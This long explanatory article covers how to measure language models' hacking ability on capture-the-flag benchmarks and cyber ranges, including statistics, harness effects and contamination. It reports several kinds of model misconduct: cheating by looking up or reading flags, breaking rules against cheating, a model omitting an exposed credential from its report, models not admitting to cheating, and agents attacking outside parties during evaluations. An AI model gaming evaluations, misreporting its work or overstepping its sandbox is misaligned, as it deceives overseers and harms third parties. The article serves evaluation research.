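| 10 | 10 | ±20 points |
| 50 | 2 | ±11 points |
| 100 | 1 | ±10 points |

The formula assumes that the challenges are a random sample from a larger pool. Nobody picks challenges at random, so the real uncertainty about other targets is probably larger. A tester who cares only about the ten challenges in the set can ignore `V`, and repeats then work as well as new challenges. Testers also need repeats to estimate the success rate or cost per solve on a particular challenge, and repeats require no new targets.

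Repeating the same challenges can make a result look more precise than it is. Kassianik and colleagues made 117 runs per model, but on only 39 challenges. If a model's three runs on each challenge always agreed, the 117 runs would contain no more information than 39, and a margin of error that treated them as independent would be too small by a factor of 1.7. Testers can avoid this by averaging the runs on each challenge and calculating the margin from the 39 averages. Underestimates of the margin seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that typical test pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

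### Comparing models challenge by challenge

When two models attempt the same challenges, the tester can compare them on each one instead of comparing only their totals. Suppose Model A solves 14 of 20 challenges and Model B solves 8, with one run each:

| | B solved | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A solved | 8 | 6 |
| A failed | 0 | 6 |

Fisher's test uses only the totals and gives p = 0.11. The 14 challenges on which the models had the same result don't help show which is better. The models differed on the other six, and A won all of them. If they were equally good, each of the six would be like a coin toss, and the chance that one model would win all six is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%.

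The same totals, 14 and 8, would be weaker evidence if A alone had solved nine challenges and B alone had solved three, because a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 15% of the time. Readers therefore need the result for each challenge. The leaderboard for the benchmark by Shao and colleagues has these results for 15 entries.

With several runs per challenge, the tester takes the difference between the two models' success rates on each challenge, then calculates the average difference and its margin of error. *evalci*, a software library released in July 2026, automates this kind of comparison. Pairing the results this way helps most when the models find the same challenges hard. Miller estimates that if the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third. His own figures give a half if the success rates are measured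 without noise, since 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, compared with 1/6 without pairing. With only one run per challenge, the reduction is about 17%, because chance affects each model's result independently.

Miller also gives a formula for the smallest gap that a paired test would detect 80% of the time:

`smallest gap = 2.8 × sqrt((D + W/K + W/K) / n)`

`D` is the variance of the difference between the models' true success rates, which is 1/12 in the corrected example. `W` appears twice because chance affects both models' runs. Three runs on each of 39 challenges would reliably detect a gap of about 20 percentage points. One run on each of 200 challenges would detect a gap of about 13 points, and ten runs on each of those challenges would detect about 7.

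A smaller gap can be enough to separate two models when both score near 100%, because their results vary less. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Flash by 7.7 points on Cybench. If all 117 runs per model were independent and the tester ignored pairing, the 95% interval for the lead would be 0.1 to 15.3 points. Treating the repeats as independent makes this range too narrow, while ignoring the pairing probably makes it too wide. The totals don't show which effect is larger, so GPT-5.5's lead is likely but not certain to be real. The four models between 85% and 88% are too close to rank.

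### A range for the cost per solve

Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $45.75 per solve on the book-review app, but that figure rests on two successes. A tester can get a rough range by dividing the average cost of a run by each end of the Wilson interval. For Sonnet, that means dividing $9.15 by 51% and by 5.7%:

| Model | Solved | Cost per solve | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3/10 | $0.62 | $0.31 to $1.76 |
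| GPT-5.5 | 7/10 | $9.46 | $7 to $17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2/10 | $16.15 | $6 to $57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2/10 | $45.75 | $18 to $161 |

V4 Pro therefore almost certainly cost the least per solve of the four models, even though ten runs were too few to establish that GPT-5.5 succeeds more often. Sonnet probably cost more per solve than GPT-5.5, while Opus could have cost more or less than GPT-5.5.

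These ranges treat the average cost of a run as exact, although another ten runs would give a different average. The bootstrap is a common way to include both kinds of uncertainty. It repeatedly draws ten runs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. With only two successes, about 11% of the draws contain no success, which makes the cost per success infinite. The upper end of a 95% range would then be infinite too, so the bootstrap is a poor choice here.

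### How much can the harness change a score?

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (Merves, Conaway and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from seven providers on all 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench. It used a factorial design, varying several parts of the setup in combination to separate their effects. Its harness extended D-CIPHER, in which one agent plans and others carry out the plan.

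The agents' operating system and installed tools had the largest effect of any part of the setup. The success rate was 9.5 percentage points higher on a version of Kali Linux with over 100 hacking tools installed than on Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux. An agent can often install missing tools itself, but that uses up turns and can go wrong.

Extra prompting helped much less. The researchers tried tips for each category of challenge and an "auto-prompter", an agent that looks through the challenge files and writes the prompt. Both often lowered the score when the agents already had good tools. Using different models for the planner and the agents under it didn't help meaningfully, and pairing a stronger model with a weaker one did worse than using the same model throughout.

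Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most challenges, 59%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 52%. That gap is smaller than the gain from using Kali instead of Ubuntu, so a tester who ran Claude on Ubuntu and Gemini on Kali might have ranked Gemini first. The gap could also be chance. If each model tried each of the 200 challenges once, Opus solved 14 more than Gemini, which would be convincing only if there were no more than about 40 challenges that one model solved and the other didn't. Merves and colleagues say their scores partly reflect how well each model works with the harness and its provider's interface.

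Earlier results on the same benchmark compare whole harnesses. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that the original D-CIPHER solved 19.0% of the challenges and another harness, EnIGMA, solved 13.5%. The survey attributes D-CIPHER's higher score to its division of work between three agents. But with 200 challenges, the 5.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent, so the totals alone don't establish that D-CIPHER was better.

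The two harnesses also had different strengths. *D-CIPHER* (2025) describes one challenge that GPT-4o solved only in EnIGMA, by repeatedly refining a script, and another that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only in D-CIPHER, which required several steps of analysis. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) argues that the best harness is a combination of different ones. But a combination gets more than one try, so a fair comparison would give a single harness the same total budget for repeated runs.

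In a live competition, the differences between harnesses were much larger. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600 points in Claude Code and 4,900 in a proprietary harness. The agent from the Cybench study scored at most 900 with any of the three Claude models tested. That agent dates from 2024, and its design may have held back newer models. The model mattered too, since scores in both of the better harnesses fell sharply with the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

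Harnesses can also affect token use far more than the success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran the same models in different harnesses on programming tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token cap, that difference could lead to a difference in success rates. If one harness needs 100,000 tokens for a challenge and another needs 4 million, only the first succeeds under a cap of 2.5 million.

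### One harness for all, or the best for each?

Giving every model the same harness rules out better tools as the reason for a gap, but the harness may suit one model more than another. The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) showed this by changing only the format in which models had to write their commands. It tested 14 models in 80 configurations on 15 new challenges, with at least ten runs for each combination. GPT-4o's success rate was 24.7 points higher with XML, a format that uses named tags, than with JSON, which uses braces and quotation marks. The format made little difference to Claude 3 Opus. Using JSON for every model would therefore have put GPT-4o at a large disadvantage.

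These models are old, and newer ones may handle an awkward format better, but the general problem remains. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment banking tasks, ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in three harnesses, and no harness was consistently best for both.

3CB argues that important decisions, such as regulation, should depend only on the best performance anyone can get from a model. This makes sense for risk assessment, because an attacker will choose whatever harness works. The paper therefore counts a model as able to solve a challenge if it succeeds even once in any configuration.

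That rule gives an advantage to models that get more runs. In 3CB, each reported result was based on between 10 and 228 runs. A model with a 2% success rate has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 runs and a 99% chance in 228. Choosing the best configuration also exaggerates the success rate. If a model's true success rate is 50% in each of eight configurations, and each gets ten runs, the best will score about 72% on average. As with choosing a cap, the tester should choose the configuration on one set of challenges and measure the success rate on another.

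The best harness found for a model also depends on how hard someone has looked. On software repair tasks, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds that developers' own scores for recent Claude and Gemini models are 2 to 4 points above the best open-source results, and attributes this to the developers' harnesses. A tester who compares companies' published scores is therefore partly comparing their engineering teams. This is a poor way to compare the models themselves, though it may suit a buyer who will use the company's harness.

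To rank models, it is better to run all of them in at least two harnesses. If the order stays the same, it probably doesn't depend on the harness. For risk assessment, testers should tune the harness to each model, spend about the same amount on tuning each one, and report that amount. Rahjerdi's test did neither. It ran Claude in Claude Code and the other models in pi, so some of the gap between Claude and GPT-5.5 could come from the harness.

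### What testers usually do

*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers describing 18 hacking systems. The median number of runs was five, and the average was 4.6. The paper gives the range as one to six, but its table includes a system with ten runs, and the average is 4.6 only if that system is counted. The table gives no number of runs for four of the 18 systems.

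Limits varied even more. Papers that capped steps allowed between 15 and 60, and those that capped time allowed between 10 minutes and 48 hours. Happe and Cito found no paper that stopped runs at a set cost, although more than half reported costs in dollars.

They recommend at least five runs and a limit of at least 32 steps, based on what the papers typically did. Common practice is a weak reason for either number. With five runs per model on a single challenge, Fisher's test can confirm only the most extreme differences, such as five successes against one, or four against none. Five runs on each of many challenges would be much more informative. The 32-step minimum is also out of date, since DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged about 145 tool calls per run on Cybench. But *CyberEvolver* (2026) still lists budgets of 30 steps and 30 rounds for two of the agents it tested on NYU CTF Bench.

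*Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026), from the hacking training company Hack The Box, sets a higher standard for repeats. It gave ten models ten attempts at each of ten web challenges, with up to 100 turns per attempt and the same tools and prompt for every model. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can solve an easy challenge reliably. They are much less useful on the hardest challenges, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one Hard challenge once and most models solved none. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate of 2% to 40%, and none in ten with anything up to 28%. With the same 1,000 runs, Hack The Box could have given each model one attempt at 100 challenges, which would roughly halve the margin of error on the overall scores if difficulty is spread as in Miller's example.

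## When does a captured flag not show hacking skill?

More runs and more challenges reduce the effect of luck, but they don't show how a model got its flags. A harness counts a correct flag as a solve whether the model broke into the target, remembered the answer, found it online or opened a file that someone had left in the sandbox. A tester has to read the logs to tell these apart.

### Remembering the answer

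Testers call a challenge contaminated if it or its solution was in a model's training data. The model may then know the flag itself or only the method.

A remembered flag is easy to spot because it appears in the model's own text before any command has printed it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to download a program it needed, and every attempt failed. The model then called the challenge "well-known" and wrote out the flag. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes another version, in which a model writes a whole session in one reply, invents the output of its own commands, and includes the flag in that output. A remembered method is much harder to spot because the model still carries out a real attack, perhaps with suspiciously few false starts.

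Memory helps some models more than others. Kassianik and colleagues repeated their Splunk exercise without any tools, so models could use only the question and what they had learned in training. GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Sol 50.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 50.0%, but GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna earned only 13% to 18%. Some of the correct answers may have been good guesses, and the researchers say the scores are consistent with contamination but don't prove it.

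*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared old challenges with ones too new to have published solutions. It tested three older models on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench and on five contests that were still in progress, with up to three attempts per challenge at about $3 each. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old challenges and 6.3% in the live contests. Each model's success rate was 2.2 to 2.4 times as high on the old set, and the models ranked the same on both. Published solutions may have helped the models on the old challenges, or the live contests may have been harder. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

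They also told two of the models not to use anything they remembered about a challenge. Solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, which the researchers attribute mostly to contamination. But a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge.

### Looking it up

A model with web access can look up a solution it doesn't remember. When Lee and colleagues added web search to an agent, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag directly. In one case it installed the benchmark's software package and printed the flag from it. Lookups are usually easy to find in a log because the commands include the search terms and web addresses.

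In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models with a web search tool on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. In 78 of the 210 successful runs, the model searched for the solution or tried to read the flag from the sandbox, which no rule prohibited. The researchers then repeated the test with a short instruction not to do either. One model's second run failed for unrelated reasons, so the totals below cover the other 21 models.

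| Model | Flags found, no rule | Without cheating | Flags found, with rule | Without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| All 21 models | 205 | 130 | 204 | 174 |

Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, from 2 to 10. The second test suggests a much smaller effect, because with the rule in place GPT-5.4 solved 9 challenges honestly and Opus 4.8's honest solves rose from 8 to 20. Both models could therefore have earned many of the flags they had looked up. This means that leaving out every run that involved cheating gives a minimum for a model's skill, much as counting refusals as failures does. Each model had only one run per challenge,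 and the researchers warn that differences of four challenges or fewer could be chance.

Without the rule, Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65% of the challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17% and DeepSeek R1 on none. More capable models weren't consistently more or less likely to cheat.

NIST's figure for Cybench was far lower, with successful cheating in at least 0.3% of its logs. But NIST counted confirmed cases as a share of all runs, including failed ones, and its agents had to reach the web through ordinary commands.

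### Guesses, stray files and easier routes

Models rarely capture a flag by guessing. CAISI, the center at NIST that tests AI models, found that every model it checked on Cybench had tried to guess flags by combining words from the challenge description, but none had succeeded. In a log, a guess appears as a plausible phrase submitted without any work that could have revealed the flag. When the number of tries is limited, guessing is more likely to lower a score than raise it.

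A captured flag does not show hacking skill if the agent read it from a file left in the environment by mistake. CAISI's agents found one Cybench flag this way, in a configuration file they were never supposed to see. In the log, an ordinary command prints the flag before any attack has taken place. Such cases can be hard to judge because honest attempts also start with reading files. The leak helps only the models that happen to open the file.

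Sometimes a model does attack the target, but in an easier way than the builder intended. In one of CAISI's tests, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but instead sent it endless random data until it stopped responding. In ProjectDiscovery's test on 54 websites, half of all solves did not use the intended method. Six of the websites revealed the flag without any exploit, one of them after an ordinary purchase. Other solves used a different exploit from the intended one, which takes skill, but the challenge's difficulty rating may no longer apply.

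Taking a shortcut also doesn't mean the model couldn't have finished the intended attack. In one of ProjectDiscovery's runs, the model's attack on a database was working by the sixth turn. On the eleventh turn, it found an exposed credential and used it to get the flag.

### Where 1,056 flags came from

Milner and colleagues published the most detailed study of these routes in August 2026. They ran six models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max, GLM 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode, a small set called CTFTiny and a Hack The Box collection. All the models used the D-CIPHER harness, with a cap of $3 per attempt. Of 1,435 attempts, 47 were unusable and 1,056 produced the correct flag.

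For each attempt, software found where the flag first appeared. A judge model then labeled every step and identified the first one, if any, that exploited the target. If the flag came from the target after that step, the solve counted as backed by an attack. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the tested model's reasoning, and the researchers decided by hand where it had come from. Some of the counts below are calculated from their published totals.

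| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attack visible in the log | 770 | 72.9% |
| Correctly worked out in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed, with no attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up online | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Exposed flags were about nine times as common as remembered and looked-up flags combined. The nine remembered flags are a lower bound on how often memory helped, because a flag captured by remembering the method and then carrying it out would be counted in the first row.

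The four sets differed much more than the models did. These are the medians for the six models:

| Set | Attempts that found the flag | Share of those backed by an attack |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

On Cybench, 31.0% of the flags had neither an attack nor correct reasoning behind them, compared with 8.6% on CTFTiny. The Cybench figure may be higher than it would be on a working copy of the test. Kassianik and colleagues used lower caps, yet five of these six models solved between 44% and 94% of their Cybench runs. The median here was 36%, which suggests that something in the setup held the models back. In one Cybench run that Milner and colleagues describe, Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target at all and copied the flag from the organizers' published solution. If other targets were also unreachable,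 there would have been fewer honest solves, and shortcuts would make up a larger share of the captured flags.

Counting only solves backed by a visible attack lowered every model's overall score by 17 to 23 percentage points. This rule is harsh, because the models had correctly worked out 40% of the flags it removed. It also changed the overall ranking, but only models whose original scores were within about five points of each other could trade places.

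Replacing a few bad challenges wouldn't solve the problem, because only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models. On a third of the challenges that at least one model solved, models captured some flags with an attack or correct reasoning and others with neither.

The judges seem reliable enough for the study's overall findings. Milner and colleagues used two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to limit favoritism towards either company's models, and used the Claude judge's verdicts for the main results. Security researchers then rechecked 92 attempts without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7% of the verdicts that the flag had been exposed. Those percentages fit 72 out of 77 and 13 out of 15. With so few cases of exposed flags, the true rate of agreement on them could be anywhere from 62% to 96%. If the judges were wrong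 in every disagreement, and equally often in the rest of the study, the share of unsupported flags would rise from 16% to about 19%.

The researchers also tried a simpler check, searching for keywords in the command that first revealed each flag. It didn't work because it marked solves backed by an attack as suspicious about as often (28%) as unsupported ones (29%).

### Why memory makes solves look cheap

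A run that ends with a remembered flag costs almost nothing, so such runs distort the cost per solve even more than they distort the success rate. Suppose a model attempts 100 challenges once each, with a $2 cap. It solves 40 at $1 each and spends the full $2 on each of the other 60. The total is $160, or $4.00 per solve. Now suppose it remembers the flags for 20 of the 60 it would have failed, and submits each for 5 cents. It spends $121 on 60 solves, or $2.02 each.

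The model's solves appear to cost half as much as the solves of a second model with the same hacking skill but no memory of those challenges. The distortion is greatest at low spending caps. With a cap of 10 cents, the first model would solve 20% of the challenges and the second would solve none.

Leaving out the 20 challenges only partly corrects the figure. The model would have failed all of them, so the remaining 80 are easier than the original set, and the cost per solve comes to $3.00 instead of $4.00. The tester would need to replace the 20 with new challenges of similar difficulty.

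Looked-up flags probably cause less distortion in the budget used per solve, because models often try to solve the challenge themselves first. In Kouremetis and colleagues' runs without a rule against cheating, the median cheating attempt began 42% of the way through the session. A very low budget cap could prevent some of these solves by ending the run before the model searches for the flag.

When checking for shortcuts, it makes sense to start with the logs of solves that used little of the budget, especially when one model used a small fraction of what the others did on the same challenge. A quick solve doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut, since a skilled model is also quick.

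### Defenses and what they cost

Private challenges are the most direct protection against models recalling or looking up solutions. They take time to build, and other researchers can't check the results without access to them. They also become less private with use, because testing a closed model means sending the challenge to its provider.

Challenges newer than a model's training data offer similar protection and don't need to be kept secret. Contest organizers regularly release new ones, and Lee and colleagues built software that enters several agents under one team account without distorting the scoreboard. But testers can't rerun a live contest for next year's model, and contests differ in difficulty.

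ProjectDiscovery generated a new flag each time it set up a target. This takes little effort and makes a memorized flag useless, but a model can still use a memorized method to capture the new one.

The tester could also give the model only the challenge description, with no tools, and ask for the flag, which takes little compute. If the flag is long and random, a correct answer would be strong evidence that the model had memorized it. A wrong answer would be much weaker evidence that the model hadn't memorized the solution, because it might still know the method without knowing the flag.

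Cutting off the internet stops agents from looking up answers, but it also removes resources an honest solver would use. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists software packages, documentation and a database of factored numbers that helps with cryptography. CAISI now lets agents in its cyber tests install packages and visit a short list of approved sites. Safety is another reason to close test networks. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation had attacked an outside company in July, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case that month, in which agents with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

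A rule against cheating in the prompt is easy to add and helps, but some models break it. When Kouremetis and colleagues threatened models with automatic failure, the share of runs with a cheating attempt fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Web cheating fell sharply, while attempts to find the flag in the sandbox rose from 15 to 20. Rules can also be too broad. CAISI once banned looking up any further information about a flaw, which would have ruled out reading the target's public source code.

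Testers still need to read transcripts, because no other defense catches every shortcut. This takes a lot of work. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many equivalent to dozens of pages of text. Model judges can do most of the reading, but Kouremetis and colleagues found that theirs missed more in transcripts of over 100 messages. CAISI's judges became much more reliable at spotting unintended solutions when they were given the official solutions for comparison.

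Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. In ProjectDiscovery's test, the model that used the exposed credential left it out of its final report and described an ordinary solve.

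## What does a score say about real attacks?

Even a flag that a model captured with a genuine exploit comes from a target that someone set up for a test. DeepSeek V4 Pro broke into Rahjerdi's book-review app for 62 cents per solve. Anyone who concludes that a criminal could break into a real company's app for 62 cents is assuming four more things:

- The company's systems are no harder to break into than the test target.
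- Nobody notices the attack and stops it.
- The criminal has the same model and an equally good harness, and the model doesn't refuse.
- Capturing the flag amounts to getting what the criminal wants.

Ordinary capture-the-flag challenges are weak evidence for the first two. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved from public challenges to building its own cyber ranges because the challenges lacked realism and complexity and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. A typical challenge has one flawed program, while in a range the model has to use each computer it breaks into to reach the next. Ranges are therefore the best public evidence of what a score means outside the test.

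### The Last Ones

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the range that AISI also used to compare open and closed models. The range has 32 steps, from surveying a company's network to taking it over completely, and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, more than half the total.

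AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had gained access to the network. AISI had also designed the range to contain a route to the goal, so the result shows that Mythos could find a route when one existed.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Two equally good models would show a gap as large as the one between this version and the earlier one more than a third of the time by chance alone. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no earlier model had completed it.

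### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research and, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted route. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on security, reviewed the design. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

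According to Help Net Security, the network has three separately managed parts, for corporate systems, administration and research. It encrypts or signs internal traffic, runs security software on its computers and reserves a dedicated machine for administrators. The model starts on a computer running Kali Linux, with a connection to the network but no login. Its goal is to recover the stored password hash of the main administrator account in the research part. A hash is a scrambled form of a password. On Windows networks an attacker can often log in with the hash alone, so whoever has this one can control the research systems.

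The models received the goal and no other guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) gives these results, with the medians coming from its technical report:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

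Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Rahjerdi valued his own time at $250 an hour. At that rate, the median cost of $168 would buy about 40 minutes of an expert's work.

AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the hardened services, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this in its earlier ranges. This matters for the comparison with real attacks because a real network has no planted route either.

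GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its true success rate on this network between 76% and 100%. Its rate on a different company's network could be much lower.

### How closely does the range match a real network?

Zero Energy differs from a real network in many ways, and the differences don't all favor the model:

| Condition in the test | Likely effect for the model |
|---|---|
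| A setup error let it reach internal systems from the start | Easier |
| AISI had turned off Credential Guard, which protects logins held in a Windows computer's memory | Easier |
| The software lacked updates from September 2026 onward | Easier than on a fully updated network |
| Nobody responded to the attack | Easier |
| The network had no old, neglected systems | Harder |
| The network had no employees to trick | Harder |
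| The model had no internet access | Harder |
| The network used no cloud services | Unclear |

The most serious flaw was the setup error, a mistake in the router's configuration that let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the computers that face the outside. As Mathur reports, AISI describes this starting point as one of "assumed compromise". The test therefore can't show whether either model could have got in from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to fix the error and test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

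How much this weakens the result depends on how real attackers get in. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents at large organizations in the NCSC's annual report began in one of four ways: exploiting public-facing applications, exploiting remote services, misusing valid accounts or phishing. An attacker who has phished an employee or bought a stolen password usually has a working login, which the Astra models lacked. That attacker could start from a better position than the models did, even with the setup error.

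The network may be more secure than many companies' real networks, according to Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). A company with twenty years of half-forgotten servers gives an attacker more weaknesses to exploit than a network that specialists designed in five months.

The UK AI Security Institute has also described a case involving a misconfigured cloud system. A model found a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. This took less than £150 worth of tokens, though the whole project, which included running several other models, used just under £1,000 worth. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the chain. We can't tell from one case how often models succeed at this, but it suggests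 that the skills tested on ranges are also useful outside them.

### What happens when someone is watching?

Zero Energy ran automatic security software, but no person or AI system was there to respond to the attack, so the models lost little by working slowly. On a network with a security team, every extra hour gives the team another chance to notice the attack, and even the fastest run took more than five hours. A model that learns by experiment probably also makes many failed connections, which security teams look for.

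Irregular's short, single-skill tests give some direct evidence on stealth. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% both on attacking networks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra was therefore better than Sol at breaking in but about the same at hiding. If that is also true on real networks, Zero Energy is a better guide to attacks on companies with no security team than to attacks on those with a good one.

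Defenders also prevent the retries without penalty that cost per solve depends on. RAND, a US research organization, has called for testers to add defenders to ranges, but it warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. A score against one company's security team might therefore predict results against another company's team no better than a score on one app predicts results on another.

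Defenders may not keep their present advantage, though. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that cheap attacks will produce more alerts than people can investigate, so they will miss real attacks. It also argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs only one weak point while a defender has to protect them all. But a defender who can watch the whole network may need to catch only one step of an attack, and a 32-step attack gives many chances to do that. Irregular sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

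### Which models do attackers have?

AISI tested the Astra models without their cyber safeguards, which ordinary customers can't turn off. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% in tests where people tried to talk the models into forbidden hacking work. An attack like the one on Zero Energy would require much more than one successful request, because the attacker has to keep the model working for hours while OpenAI monitors the account. But a trick that works once may keep working until OpenAI notices it.

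Many attackers use cheap open-weight models or buy access to closed ones from illegal resellers, according to NCSC findings reported in O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The agency expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, based on AISI's estimates of how far they lag. Until then, a score for Astra without safeguards is better read as a forecast of the hacking ability most criminals will have than as a description of what they have now.

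Reports of real attacks are consistent with this. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers let models run ordinary hacking tools against systems connected to the internet. This changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks, but the weaknesses weren't new, and the tools gave attackers no abilities that common attackers lacked before.

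These attacks are more like thousands of cheap runs on easy challenges than like Zero Energy. The cost per solve on a well-known type of flaw, such as the open database behind Rahjerdi's app, is probably more useful for estimating their harm than a result on the hardest range.

Counts of real attacks also need some caution. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Part of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. It can also be hard to tell whether an attacker used a model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions that month appeared to involve AI, but the government is still investigating and hasn't identified the tools.

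### Can novices do it?

A low price matters more if people without hacking skills can take advantage of it. In an earlier RAND study, participants had up to eight hours to attempt a set of capture-the-flag challenges with help from leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference. Almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even among participants with some background in security.

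In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges.

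The researchers changed two things at once, and either could explain much of the striking improvement. The models were newer, and they worked as agents that ran their own commands, whereas the earlier chatbots could only advise a person. The researchers also operated Claude Code themselves and sometimes had to work around a process that had stopped responding, which a novice might not know how to do. Repeating the study with new participants would settle this.

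One of the costs was also too low. A model found that a different model had already partly broken into its target, and it used that progress to save time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning for real companies that clean up only part of an intrusion. If every target had been properly reset, the total would be somewhat higher, but probably still small.

The RAND test makes it plausible that a novice could direct the technical part of a simple attack. A novice criminal would still have to choose a victim, avoid getting caught and turn the break-in into money.

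### From a flag to a finished attack

The goal in Zero Energy was closer to a real attacker's goal than finding a string in a text file is. An attacker who controlled the research systems could probably copy the company's research. But AISI stopped the test at the password hash, so the models never had to find the valuable files and get them out. A ransomware group would also have to disable the backups and encrypt the data before anyone intervened.

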